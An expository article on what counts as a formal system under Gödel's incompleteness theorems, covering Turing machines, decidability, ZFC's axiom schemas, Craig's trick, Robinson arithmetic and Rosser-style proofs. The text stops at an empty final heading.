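# What counts as a formal system in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and when a computer program is one

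## What Gödel's theorems say, and why it matters what they apply to

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel found in 1930 and published the following year. They concern formal systems, which are roughly theories whose language, axioms and proofs are specified so exactly that a machine could check them. According to the first theorem, any such system that is free of contradiction and contains a little arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement of arithmetic. According to the second, such a system cannot prove that it is free of contradiction.

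Gödel had been trying to help with a project of the mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to put mathematics into axiom systems that would settle every question, and then to prove by elementary means that those systems were consistent. The theorems ended most of that hope. People have since used them to argue about minds and machines. In *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, the logician Solomon Feferman surveys the argument that no machine can match the human mathematical mind, whose proponents include the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Other people draw conclusions about what computers can never do. All of these arguments require the machine in question to be, or to correspond to, a formal system of the right kind, and one can check whether it does.

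### A formal system in miniature

A simple system can be built only for stating which numbers are even. Its *sentences* are the strings "n is even" and "n is not even", with any numeral in place of n, and each is the negation of the other. It has one *axiom*, a sentence that anyone may write down without argument, which is "0 is even". It also has one *rule of inference*, which allows a new sentence to be written from an old one. Given "n is even", one may write the same sentence with a numeral larger by 2. Here is a proof in this system.

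1. 0 is even (axiom)
2. 2 is even (by the rule, from line 1)
3. 4 is even (by the rule, from line 2)

A *proof* is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A *theorem* of the system is the last line of some proof, so "4 is even" is a theorem. Someone can check the three lines by comparing strings and adding 2, without knowing what "even" means.

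The system is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, because it never proves a sentence containing "not". It is not *complete*, because a complete system proves either the sentence or its negation for every sentence in its language, and this one proves neither "3 is even" nor "3 is not even". This is easy to fix by adding the axiom "1 is not even" and a rule leading from "n is not even" to "n + 2 is not even". The enlarged system proves or disproves every sentence in its language.

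Both versions are also *sound*, meaning that they prove only true sentences. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. If the single axiom were "1 is even", the system would prove that every odd number is even, and it would never contradict itself. This is why Peter Smith warns in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (2013) that logicians say a system "proves" a sentence whenever a derivation exists, whether or not the sentence is true.

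### Algorithms, Turing machines and two kinds of set

The phrase "a machine could check them" also needs an exact meaning. An *algorithm* is a list of step-by-step instructions, fixed in advance, that leaves no room for judgement, luck or outside help. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave this idea a mathematical form by describing an imaginary machine. It has finitely many internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it shifts one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing modelled the machine on a person working with pencil on squared paper, and argued that any calculation by rule breaks down into such moves.

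Nobody has successfully challenged that claim. Every serious rival definition of computability has turned out to cover the same functions. Smith points out that a modern programming language such as C++ covers them too, if we ignore limits on time and memory, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable here. Ignoring those limits admits programs that would take far too long to finish in practice. This doesn't weaken the interesting results here, because they are negative. If no program could do something with unlimited time and memory, no actual computer can do it with less.

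Two properties of sets, both defined using programs, are easily confused. A set is *decidable* if some program, given any candidate, always stops with a correct answer about whether it is in the set. The set of prime numbers is decidable. A set is *recursively enumerable* if some program can list its members so that each one eventually appears, even if the list never ends. Every decidable set is recursively enumerable, because a program can test the candidates one by one and print those that pass.

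Some sets can be listed by a program even though no program can decide what belongs to them. The standard example is the set of programs that halt. To list them, a program can put all programs in order, each paired with an input, then run the first for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down each program that halts. A program that halts after a billion steps will eventually appear on the list. But if a program has not yet appeared, the list doesn't show whether it will halt later or run forever.

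No program can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. If some program H could, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the program halts, and stops if it doesn't. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing's own version was about machines that print digits. He showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing digits forever, or even whether it will ever print a 0.

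The same distinction applies to formal systems. A program can run through all finite sequences of sentences, check which are proofs, and print the last line of each proof, so the theorems of any formal system are recursively enumerable. If the system is also consistent and complete, its theorems are decidable, because a program can list theorems until either the given sentence or its negation appears, and completeness guarantees that one of them will.

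### The two theorems

In its modern form, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem runs roughly as follows.

> Any consistent formal system F in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that F's language contains sentences that F neither proves nor disproves.

The formal system F needs to contain only a small amount of arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, known as Q, is enough. It has seven simple axioms for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication. F can contain Q directly or in translation, as set theory does.

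> If F is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

For this second theorem Peano arithmetic (PA), which is Q together with the principle of mathematical induction, is more than enough.

The halting problem gives a short argument for a version of the first theorem. Statements of the form "this program halts on this input" translate into arithmetic. Suppose F were sound and complete and contained Q. Then F would prove, for each program, either that it halts or that it does not, and because F is sound, it would prove only the true one. Searching through F's proofs would therefore decide whether any given program halts, but no procedure can do that for every program. So for at least one program, F proves neither that it halts nor that it does not. That program runs forever, because if it halted,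 F could prove that it does by tracing the run step by step. The Open Logic Project's textbook *Incompleteness and Computability* gives a similar argument that assumes only consistency. Such arguments show that an undecided sentence exists without producing one.

Gödel produced one. He assigned a code number to every symbol, sentence and proof of F, so that "x is the number of a proof of the sentence with number y" became a relation between numbers, and one that F can confirm or refute in each particular case. Out of this relation he built a formula Prov(y), true when some number codes a proof of sentence number y. He then constructed, by a technique called diagonalization, a sentence G for which F proves

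G ↔ ¬Prov(g),

where g is G's own code number and the symbols ↔ and ¬ stand for "if and only if" and "not". Suppose that F proved G. Some number would code that proof, F would therefore prove Prov(g), and by the equivalence F would prove ¬G as well. A consistent F thus has no proof of G. But then Prov(g) is false, and so G is true. G is the *Gödel sentence* of F. Popular accounts have it that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable, a figure of speech that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises taking with a grain of salt: F proves only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, and G itself is an enormously long statement about numbers.

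To show that F does not prove ¬G either, Gödel needed an assumption stronger than consistency. He required that there be no property for which F proves that some number has it and also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. He called this ω-consistency. Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, removed the need for this assumption by using a different sentence. Rosser's sentence is equivalent, in F, to the statement that for every proof of that same sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code number. If F is consistent, it proves neither Rosser's sentence nor its negation, so the modern statement of the theorem assumes consistency rather than ω-consistency.

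The second theorem comes from repeating the first half of Gödel's reasoning inside F. Given the extra arithmetic, F proves "if Con(F), then G". A consistent F does not prove G, so it cannot prove Con(F) either. This takes away little reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language, including the one that states its own consistency. A proof of Con(F) in F would therefore never have been a good reason to trust F.

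### Unprovable in which system?

The first theorem concerns provability in one particular system. For any sentence that F leaves open, another system proves it, such as the one formed by adding the sentence to F as an axiom. F + G, for example, proves G in one line. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths cannot be proved in any system, though many people read it that way.

Adding an axiom permanently closed the gap in the system of even numbers, but adding G to F does not. If F is sound, F + G is also a sound formal system that contains arithmetic, so it has a new Gödel sentence that it does not prove. Adding that sentence leads to a third Gödel sentence. Smith calls such theories "incompletable".

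Some sentences that are unprovable in one system can be proved in another, so adding one as an axiom is not always arbitrary. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence of numbers of a certain kind, however fast it grows at first, eventually reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. By the second theorem, PA cannot justify that form of induction.

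The popular reading is partly right. ZFC, the standard set theory, is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, yet if it is consistent, some truths of arithmetic are unprovable in it. Proving one of these would require principles that mathematicians do not currently take for granted. This is a real limit on current methods, but it is still relative to a particular system, ZFC.

### What has to be true of the machine

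Gödel's theorems are about what some formal system F does not prove. Anyone who uses them to argue that a machine cannot do X must therefore say which system F is, show that it meets the theorems' conditions, and explain how F's failure to prove something implies that the machine cannot do X. In a postscript that Feferman quotes, Gödel wrote that a formal system can be defined as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas". A program that prints the digits of π does not fit this definition because it produces no formulas, though it is as much a Turing machine as a program that prints the theorems of PA.

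If the account breaks down at any point, it does not follow that the machine can do X. Gödel's theorem has simply given no reason to think that it can't, and some other result may; the halting argument, for one, needed no axioms. The checks come in this order:

1. Is there a language with exactly specified sentences, a set of axioms that a program can recognise, and a notion of proof that a program can check?
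2. Does the resulting system contain enough arithmetic, either directly or in translation?
3. Is the system consistent, and how does anyone know?
4. What links the program to the system? The system may be a theory that describes how the program runs, or its theorems may be the sentences that the program asserts, in which case someone has to settle which of the program's outputs count as assertions.

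## First check: language, axioms and proofs

A theory is a formal system if a program could take any purported proof and determine correctly, in finitely many steps, whether it is a proof in that theory. In Feferman's version of the definition, the program needs three things to do this.

1. A language, which consists of basic symbols and a grammar. A program can tell whether any given string of symbols is a sentence.
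2. A decidable set of axioms. A program can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom.
3. Rules of inference that a program can apply. Given some sentences and a proposed conclusion, it can tell whether a rule permits the step.

With these in place, a program can check a purported proof line by line. If a line is an axiom, the program moves on to the next. Otherwise, it tries every rule on every choice of earlier lines, and rejects the whole sequence if nothing produces the line. The number of choices is always finite. For the hundredth line and a rule that takes two earlier lines, it is 99 × 99, or 9,801. The set of proofs is therefore decidable, and so is the relation "this sequence is a proof of that sentence", which Gödel turned into a relation between numbers.

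None of this depends on what the sentences mean. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, quotes a 1933 lecture in which Gödel insisted that rules of inference refer only to the outward structure of formulas. He said that someone "who knew nothing about mathematics" could apply them, and so could a machine. An axiom of a formal system need not be obvious or even true, although the word traditionally meant a truth too obvious to need proof. There may also be infinitely many axioms. The definition requires only that we can recognise a proof when given one, not that we can find one.

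### From checking proofs to listing theorems

The program that lists a system's theorems checks every finite sequence of sentences and prints the last line of each proof, so it needs an order in which to check them. Putting a separator such as a semicolon between the lines turns each sequence into a single string. A finite alphabet is enough to write all these strings, because the variables can be written as x, x′, x″ and so on, so there are only finitely many strings of each length. The program checks the strings of length 1 in alphabetical order, then those of length 2, and so on. Every theorem has a proof of some finite length, so the program eventually prints it.

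Feferman writes this procedure as a function f on numbers. If n is the code of a proof, f(n) is the code of its last line. For every other n, f(n) is the code of a fixed theorem, so f always returns the code of a theorem.

The procedure is hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, and 100 symbols is very short for a proof. Gödel described another drawback in a 1934 lecture in New York, published in von Plato's edition *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*. He said that one could easily build a machine to turn out correct consequences of the axioms, but that it would do so at random and so would not produce the results anyone was interested in.

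He described two such machines more fully in a logic course at Notre Dame in 1939, as Sieg reports. One has a crank, and at each turn it writes down a logical truth of the predicate calculus, the logic of "every" and "some". With enough turns, it writes down any given logical truth. The other is a typewriter with a bell that rings when someone types a logical truth of propositional logic, the logic of words like "and", "or" and "not". Gödel pointed out that nobody could build such a typewriter for the whole predicate calculus, because Church and Turing had shown that its logical truths are undecidable. For every formal system, a machine like the typewriter can check whether something is a proof, and a machine like the crank can list the theorems. Only for some systems can a machine like the typewriter also decide whether a formula is a theorem.

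### ZFC as a worked example

ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but it meets the same conditions as the little system of even numbers.

Its language has one symbol of its own, ∈, which stands for "is a member of". The others belong to logic: = for identity, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ↔ for "if and only if", ∀ for "every", ∃ for "there is", and brackets. Variables such as x, y and z range over sets. The shortest formulas are x ∈ y and x = y, where x and y can be any variables. Longer formulas are made by putting ¬, ∀x or ∃x in front of a formula, or by joining two formulas with a connective and enclosing the result in brackets. A variable is *free* in a formula if no ∀ or ∃ governs it, and a formula without free variables is a sentence. For example, ∃x x ∈ y is not a sentence, because y is free in it. Putting ∀y in front gives the sentence ∀y∃x x ∈ y, which is false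 because the empty set has no members. To check whether a string is a formula, a program undoes these steps from the outside in until it reaches the shortest formulas or finds a part that none of the steps could have produced.

Set theorists use many more symbols than this, but as Gödel remarked in New York, the extra symbols are only abbreviations. For example, x ⊆ y ("x is a subset of y") is short for ∀z(z ∈ x → z ∈ y). A program can replace each abbreviation with what it stands for.

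Several of the axioms are single sentences. The axiom of extensionality, for one, reads

∀x∀y(∀z(z ∈ x ↔ z ∈ y) → x = y),

or, in words, sets with the same members are the same set. In a common presentation there are seven axioms of this kind, and a program can store them and compare a candidate with each, symbol by symbol.

The rest of the axioms come from two *schemas*, which are templates with a gap. The schema of separation is

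∀x∃y∀z(z ∈ y ↔ (z ∈ x ∧ φ)).

Here φ stands for any formula in which y is not free. If φ has free variables other than x and z, the axiom begins with a ∀ for each of them. Each φ gives one axiom, under which every set x has a subset y containing exactly the members of x that satisfy φ. For example, if φ is ∃w w ∈ z, then y is the set of nonempty members of x.

Infinitely many formulas can take the place of φ, so a program cannot store all the resulting axioms, but it can recognise each one. Given a candidate, it sets aside any extra quantifiers at the front and compares the rest with the fixed part of the template. It then checks that whatever stands in the place of φ is a formula in which y is not free, and that the quantifiers at the front bind all the variables they should. Each step ends, so the program always reaches an answer.

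The condition about y matters. Suppose somebody proposes the following sentence as an instance of separation.

∀x∃y∀z(z ∈ y ↔ (z ∈ x ∧ ¬z ∈ y))

It fits the template except for the final y. If it were an axiom, then for any x with a member z, we could conclude that z is in y exactly when z is not in y. The program rejects the candidate because y is free in the formula ¬z ∈ y, so it doesn't need to derive the contradiction.

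The schema of replacement is longer but works in the same way. Its instances are

∀x(∀u(u ∈ x → ∃!v φ) → ∃y∀v(v ∈ y ↔ ∃u(u ∈ x ∧ φ))),

where ∃! abbreviates "there is exactly one" and y is again not free in φ. In words, if φ pairs every member u of a set x with exactly one thing v, then those things themselves form a set. Peano arithmetic also has infinitely many axioms, since its principle of induction is a schema with one instance for every formula of the right kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes checking whether a sentence is such an instance as a "routine mechanical task".

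The remaining condition concerns rules of inference. ZFC takes these from ordinary logic, along with some purely logical axioms, which are also instances of schemas. One schema is ∀xA(x) → A(a), meaning that whatever holds of everything holds of a. A program can also check the condition on this schema, which is that no quantifier inside A captures the new letter a. The National Academy of Sciences' *Kurt Gödel* (2024) gives two examples that carry over to set theory. The formula ∀x∃b x ∈ b → ∃b a ∈ b is an axiom, but ∀x∃a x ∈ a → ∃a a ∈ a is not. If it were, we could infer from the fact that every set belongs to some set that some set belongs to itself, which ZFC refutes.

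The main rule of inference allows B as a new line of a proof once A and A → B are earlier lines. Suppose line 1 is the axiom of extensionality, and line 2, an instance of a logical schema, is line 1 followed by an arrow and a second formula. The program will then accept the second formula as line 3. A line in the middle of a proof may contain free variables, but the last line must be a sentence to count as a theorem.

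### Consistency is a separate matter

ZFC passes this check whether or not it is consistent, since even an inconsistent theory can pass. For example, dropping "z ∈ x" from the schema of separation leaves ∃y∀z(z ∈ y ↔ φ), under which every condition determines a set. A program recognises instances of the new schema as easily as those of the old one, so the resulting theory is still a formal system. But it is inconsistent, by Russell's paradox. If φ is ¬z ∈ z, then y is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and y is a member of itself exactly when it isn't.

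Some writers make consistency part of the definition of a formal system, but Feferman, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Gödel treat it as a separate condition. In a 1963 note reprinted in Sieg (2020), *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Gödel stated his theorems for "every consistent formal system", where "consistent" would be redundant if the definition already included it. The theorems need consistency as a hypothesis because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and is therefore complete.

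There is also a practical reason to keep recognisable axioms and consistency apart. Reading the templates is enough to see that ZFC's axioms are recognisable, but no such inspection can show in general whether a theory is consistent. A single axiom A is inconsistent exactly when ¬A is a logical truth. A program that could detect inconsistency in every case could therefore decide which formulas of the predicate calculus are logical truths, as Gödel's typewriter would, and no such machine can be built.

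### Must the axioms be decidable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the axioms to be decidable. Other definitions require only that they be recursively enumerable, meaning that a program can list them. The usual argument for the stricter requirement is that readers of a proof must be able to tell whether each premise is an axiom.

Franzen (1997), in *decidability of sets of axioms*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, wrote that he had often given this argument himself but no longer found it convincing. One problem is that it requires more than decidability. A set is decidable if a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone knows which program it is. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain program P ever halts, and somebody proposes a theory whose only axiom is "P halts" if P does halt and "P never halts" if it doesn't. Either way the set of axioms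 is finite, and so decidable by one of two very short programs, but that doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which of the two to use. Franzen concluded that, for the purpose of checking, the program itself has to count as an implicit part of the proof.

A recursively enumerable set of axioms works as well as a decidable one if a proof can include the computation that generates each axiom it uses. If the program that lists the axioms prints one as its 5,000th item, the proof's author writes "item 5,000" beside it, and the referee runs the program that far to check. If item 5,000 is a different sentence, the referee rejects the proof. This check always ends, even if no program can decide which sentences are axioms.

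The same theories qualify under both definitions, because every theory with a recursively enumerable set of axioms also has a decidable set, as William Craig showed in 1953. According to *Craig's theorem* (2010), what philosophers call Craig's theorem is a corollary of this simpler observation.

1. Take a program that lists the axioms, and call them A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on in the order in which they appear.
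2. Replace the n-th axiom by n copies of itself joined by "and". The new axioms are A₁, then A₂ ∧ A₂, then A₃ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₃, and so on.
3. Each new axiom is logically equivalent to the old one, since repeating a statement adds nothing to it. The theorems therefore stay the same.
4. To decide whether a given sentence is a new axiom, count its symbols. The n-th new axiom has at least n symbols, so a sentence with 50 symbols can only be one of the first 50. Run the listing program until it has produced 50 axioms, make the copies, and compare. (If the list stops sooner, the set is finite and there is less to compare.)

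For an example, take a language with a name for every program and a single predicate H, for "halts". Let the axioms be H(p) for every program p that halts. These are recursively enumerable but not decidable, because deciding them would solve the halting problem. Suppose that program 7 is the first to turn up on the list, followed by program 3 and then program 12. The new axioms begin

H(7)
H(3) ∧ H(3)
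H(12) ∧ H(12) ∧ H(12).

H(5) ∧ H(5) is not an axiom. It has two copies of H(5), so it could only be the second axiom, and the second axiom is about program 3. We still don't know whether program 5 halts. It may turn up as the 900th item in the list, in which case its axiom is 900 copies of H(5) joined by ∧, and H(5) is a theorem. If it never turns up, it has no axiom. The trick makes the axioms decidable because the number of copies in each one gives its place in the list, but deciding what is a theorem remains as hard as before.

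Nobody would choose such axioms for doing mathematics. Franzen called them "distinctly unnatural" and concluded that decidability is an awkward halfway point. If recursively enumerable axioms are not good enough for some purpose, he suggested, it is usually better to require schemas like those of Peano arithmetic or ZFC, or something close to them, than decidability.

Craig's trick gives a convenient test for applying Gödel's theorems. If a set of sentences contains all its logical consequences, it is the set of theorems of some formal system exactly when a program can list its members.

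### A theory that fails

*True arithmetic* is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. It has the same language as Peano arithmetic, so a program can recognise the sentences of that language. We can take all the true ones as axioms and add the usual rules of logic. Every theorem then has a one-line proof. The theory is consistent because a sentence and its negation are never both true, and it is complete because one of them always is. It also contains Robinson arithmetic, so if it were a formal system, it would refute Gödel's first theorem.

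It lacks a program to list the axioms. With such a program we could solve the halting problem. For any program p, either "p halts" or "p never halts" is true, so we would only have to run it until one of them appeared in the list. Franzen's way of writing proofs and Craig's trick don't help, because both start from a list.

Some parts of true arithmetic qualify. A program can check equations between particular numbers, such as 17 × 3 = 51, by working them out, so the true ones form a decidable set. The true sentences of the form "p halts" are recursively enumerable, and Craig's trick turns them into a decidable set of axioms. But the true sentences of the form "p never halts" are not recursively enumerable. If a program could list them, we could run it alongside one that lists the programs that halt, wait for p to appear on one of the two lists, and again decide the halting problem.

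Adding axioms to Peano arithmetic one at a time never completes it, and adding infinitely many may not complete it either. For example, we can add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. A program can generate all of these axioms, so the combined theory is still a formal system and has its own Gödel sentence. True arithmetic, the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, is a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, but it is not a formal system because no program can generate a set of axioms for it.

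The phrase "arithmetic is incomplete" is therefore a little loose, since the set of arithmetical truths is complete and only the formal systems meant to capture it are incomplete. The example also shows that Gödel's theorems don't apply to something just because it has a precise language and a definite set of accepted sentences. Anyone who claims that all the facts about a universe, or everything an ideal reasoner would accept, must form a formal system still has to explain why a program could list them.

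### How the definition became general

In his 1931 paper, Gödel proved his theorem without the definition that opened this section. His proof covered one particular system, P, a variant of the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and extensions of P that keep its language and have a *primitive recursive* set of axioms. Roughly, this means that a program can tell whether a formula is an axiom using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Such programs can recognise the instances of ZFC's schemas and carry out most procedures that come up in practice, but not every algorithm. Wilhelm Ackermann had already described a computable function that grows too fast for any of them to compute. Gödel suggested that his proof would also work for set theory, but did not show it.

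To state the theorem for all formal systems, Gödel would have needed an exact account of what it means to decide something mechanically, and nobody had one. In a July 1932 seminar in Vienna, whose text von Plato also includes, he required that one be able to decide in finitely many steps whether a formula is an axiom. He then restated this as requiring that the axioms be "recursively defined". At that time he still used "recursive" to mean what logicians now call primitive recursive, so the restatement was narrower than the original requirement.

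He widened the notion in lectures at Princeton in 1934, where he defined *general recursive* functions as those whose values can be calculated from a set of equations by elementary steps of replacement. He adapted the idea from a 1931 letter from the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Herbrand had also demanded an elementary proof that the equations always give exactly one value, but Gödel dropped the demand for a proof. His definition turned out to cover exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Yet, as Sieg points out, Gödel did not then regard it as an exact account of calculability, and when Alonzo Church proposed a different definition, which also turned out to be equivalent, Gödel told him it was "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

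In New York that same spring, Gödel nevertheless said that his results held for "whatever formal system we may choose", provided that it contains arithmetic and proves no false arithmetical statement. This is hard to reconcile with a letter of 1968, in which he recalled that it became plausible to him only in late 1935 that they were valid for all formal systems. Perhaps in New York he meant any formalisation of mathematics of the kind he had just described, with a few axioms and rules, rather than formal systems in the most general sense.

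Gödel seems to have changed his mind because of an observation about computing that he published in 1936. It concerns a sequence of stronger and stronger systems of arithmetic, which cover numbers, then sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up the sequence makes more sentences provable but no more functions computable, so Gödel called computability "absolute", unlike provability. He later extended this claim to every formal system that contains arithmetic. Sieg sees a circularity here. Proving the extended claim requires a definition of "formal system". If the definition requires the axioms and rules to be general recursive, the proof works, but it can no longer serve as evidence that general recursiveness is the right way to define "formal".

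Turing's 1936 analysis avoids the circle because it starts with a person calculating on paper rather than a system of logic. Sieg draws two limits from it. The person can recognise only a limited number of different arrangements of symbols at a glance, and can change only those arrangements. Gödel's calculations with equations break these limits, since a single step may require someone to recognise a number of any length and substitute it for a complicated expression. Turing argued that one of his machines can calculate whatever a person can calculate within the limits. Sieg stops short of calling this a proof, because Turing started from calculation on ordinary two-dimensional paper and assumed without argument that a one-dimensional tape would do as well. The argument is rigorous for a person working along a single line of symbols, and logicians have since extended it to far more general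 arrangements.

Gödel came to think that Turing had settled what counts as a formal system. In a 1951 lecture that he never published, he said the "most satisfactory way" to define a finite procedure was Turing's. In 1963 he added a note to a reprinting of the 1931 paper, crediting Turing's work with "a precise and unquestionably adequate definition of the general notion of formal system". He wrote that this definition made it possible to prove both theorems rigorously for every consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic. In 1964 he went further and identified formal systems with mechanical procedures for producing formulas.

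The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gödel's 1931 result was already very general, more so than it seemed at the time, and Craig's trick is one way to see why. If a program can list a set of axioms, some primitive recursive procedure can list them too, perhaps with repetitions. Making copies of the items on that second list gives a primitive recursive set of axioms with the same theorems. So the restriction to primitive recursive axioms excluded no formal system in P's language, although it did exclude some ways of presenting one. Gödel could hardly have said so in 1931, because the claim is about everything a program can list, and nobody had yet defined a program.

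## Second check: arithmetic and consistency

Anyone who applies Gödel's first theorem to a theory that passes the first check must also show that the theory contains enough arithmetic and is consistent. The enlarged system of even numbers is a formal system, but it is complete because its language can express almost no arithmetic. A formal system that contradicts itself is also complete.

### How much arithmetic is enough

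"Enough" arithmetic usually means Robinson arithmetic, or Q. Its language has the symbols 0, S (for "successor"), + and ×. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Cheng, 2020) gives its seven axioms as follows.

1. ∀x∀y(Sx = Sy → x = y)
2. ∀x Sx ≠ 0
3. ∀x(x ≠ 0 → ∃y x = Sy)
4. ∀x x + 0 = x
5. ∀x∀y x + Sy = S(x + y)
6. ∀x x × 0 = 0
7. ∀x∀y x × Sy = (x × y) + x

The first three axioms mean that different numbers have different successors, that 0 is not a successor, and that every other number is one. The rest are rules for calculating. To work out 2 + 1, for example, we write it as SS0 + S0. Axiom 5 turns this into S(SS0 + 0), and axiom 4 turns that into SSS0, which is 3.

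Q proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers in this way, but hardly any general laws. For example, it proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y. To see why, add two objects, a and b, to the natural numbers, and let each be its own successor. Let a + n = a and b + n = b for every natural number n, and let x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, including a and b. The axioms for successor and addition still hold, and we can extend multiplication so that axioms 6 and 7 hold too. But a + b = a and b + a = b, so the axioms don't imply the law. PA proves it by induction.

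Q is enough for the first theorem because the proof needs only particular calculations. If a program decides a set of numbers, then some formula A(x) *represents* the set, meaning that Q proves A(n) for each number n in the set and ¬A(n) for each n outside it. To write this formula, we have to describe the program's run, a sequence of stages, in a language whose variables stand only for single numbers.

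Gödel solved this problem with remainders. Dividing 67 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 4, and the divisors are 2 × 1 + 1, 2 × 2 + 1 and 2 × 3 + 1. The pair 67 and 2 therefore encodes the sequence 1, 2, 4, and every other finite sequence has a pair that encodes it in the same way. Q has no symbol for powers, but we can express "2 to the power 2 is 4" by writing that some pair encodes a sequence that starts with 1, doubles at each step, and reaches 4 after two steps. For a program, we write that some pair encodes a sequence of stages, each of which follows from the one before by the program's instructions. The method uses both addition and multiplication.

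The theorem also holds for some theories that are too weak to contain Q. One is R, whose axioms are the sums and products of particular numbers and a few equally simple facts about their order. Cheng has proved that there is no weakest theory that the theorem covers, if we measure weakness by how hard it is to compute what a theory proves. Containing Q is therefore a convenient sufficient condition, but not a necessary one.

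### Arithmetic in translation

ZFC has no symbols for 0, successor, addition or multiplication, but it proves the axioms of Q once they are translated into the language of sets. Logicians call such a translation an *interpretation*, and constructing one takes four steps.

1. Choose a formula N(x) to pick out the objects that will serve as numbers.
2. Choose a formula to replace each arithmetical symbol.
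3. Translate the axioms of Q, restricting "every" and "there is" to objects that satisfy N.
4. Prove the translated axioms in the other theory, and prove that the translated operations always have exactly one value.

In ZFC, the empty set ∅ usually serves as 0, and the successor of x is the set x ∪ {x}, which has x itself as a member along with all the members of x. This makes 1 the set {∅} and 2 the set {∅, {∅}}, so that each number is the set of all smaller numbers. The formula y = Sx becomes

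∀z(z ∈ y ↔ (z ∈ x ∨ z = x)).

N(x) is a formula meaning that x belongs to every set that contains ∅ and the successor of each of its members. We translate x + y = z as the statement that some function, which is a set of pairs, starts at x, takes the successor y times, and ends at z. Axiom 2 then becomes the statement that x ∪ {x} is never empty when x is a number, which is easy to prove because x ∪ {x} contains x. The other axioms take more work, but ZFC proves them all, along with the translated induction axioms of PA.

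We can now turn a proof in Q into a proof in ZFC by translating each line and filling in some logical steps. So if Q were inconsistent, ZFC would be too. One theory can interpret another that has a different subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of interpreting a simple theory of ancestors in arithmetic. A theory needs very little to interpret Q. Cheng notes that a set theory with an empty set and a way to add one member to any set is enough, as is a small theory about joining strings of letters. A theory about text can therefore contain Q even though it isn't about numbers.

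### A short proof of the first theorem

In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, McGee (2005) derives the first theorem from facts about decidability, using a result he credits, in its essentials, to Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. The proof combines two claims: the theorems of a consistent, complete formal system are decidable, and the theorems of a consistent theory that contains Q are not. So no consistent formal system that contains Q is complete.

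The earlier search for a sentence A or its negation settles the claim about complete systems. Proving the claim about Q takes five steps. Let T be a consistent theory that contains Q.

1. Suppose that some program decides which sentences are theorems of T.
2. Put all the formulas of arithmetic with one free variable in a list, A₀(x), A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on. (If T has another language, use their translations.)
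3. Let K be the set of all numbers n for which T does not prove Aₙ(n). K is decidable, because we can write out Aₙ(n) and give it to the program.
4. Since T contains Q, some formula on the list represents K in T. Call it Aₖ(x). T proves Aₖ(n) for each n in K, and ¬Aₖ(n) for each n outside K.
5. Now take k itself. If T does not prove Aₖ(k), then k is in K, so T does prove Aₖ(k) after all. If T proves Aₖ(k), then k is outside K, so T also proves ¬Aₖ(k) and is inconsistent. Both cases are impossible, so the program in step 1 does not exist.

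T must be a formal system because the search for A or ¬A needs a list of T's theorems, and the search always ends because T is complete. Step 4 uses Q, and step 5 uses consistency. The search also uses consistency, because finding ¬A has to mean that A is not a theorem. The proof never assumes that T's theorems are true, so it covers more systems than the argument from the halting problem, which required soundness.

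This proof doesn't produce an undecided sentence. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, constructs one for any consistent system F that can reason about programs. His program B takes the text of a program and searches through F's proofs. If it first finds a proof that the given program never halts on its own text, B halts. If it first finds a proof that the given program does halt on its own text, B loops forever.

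When B is run on its own text, it searches for a proof in F that it halts or that it never halts. If it finds a proof that it never halts, it halts, and the trace of the run gives a proof of this in F. If it finds a proof that it halts, it enters the loop, and F can prove that too. Either way F would be inconsistent, so if F is consistent, it contains neither proof and B searches forever. The sentence "B never halts on its own text" is then true but not provable in F. This argument is Rosser's method in the form of a program.

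### Theories that escape

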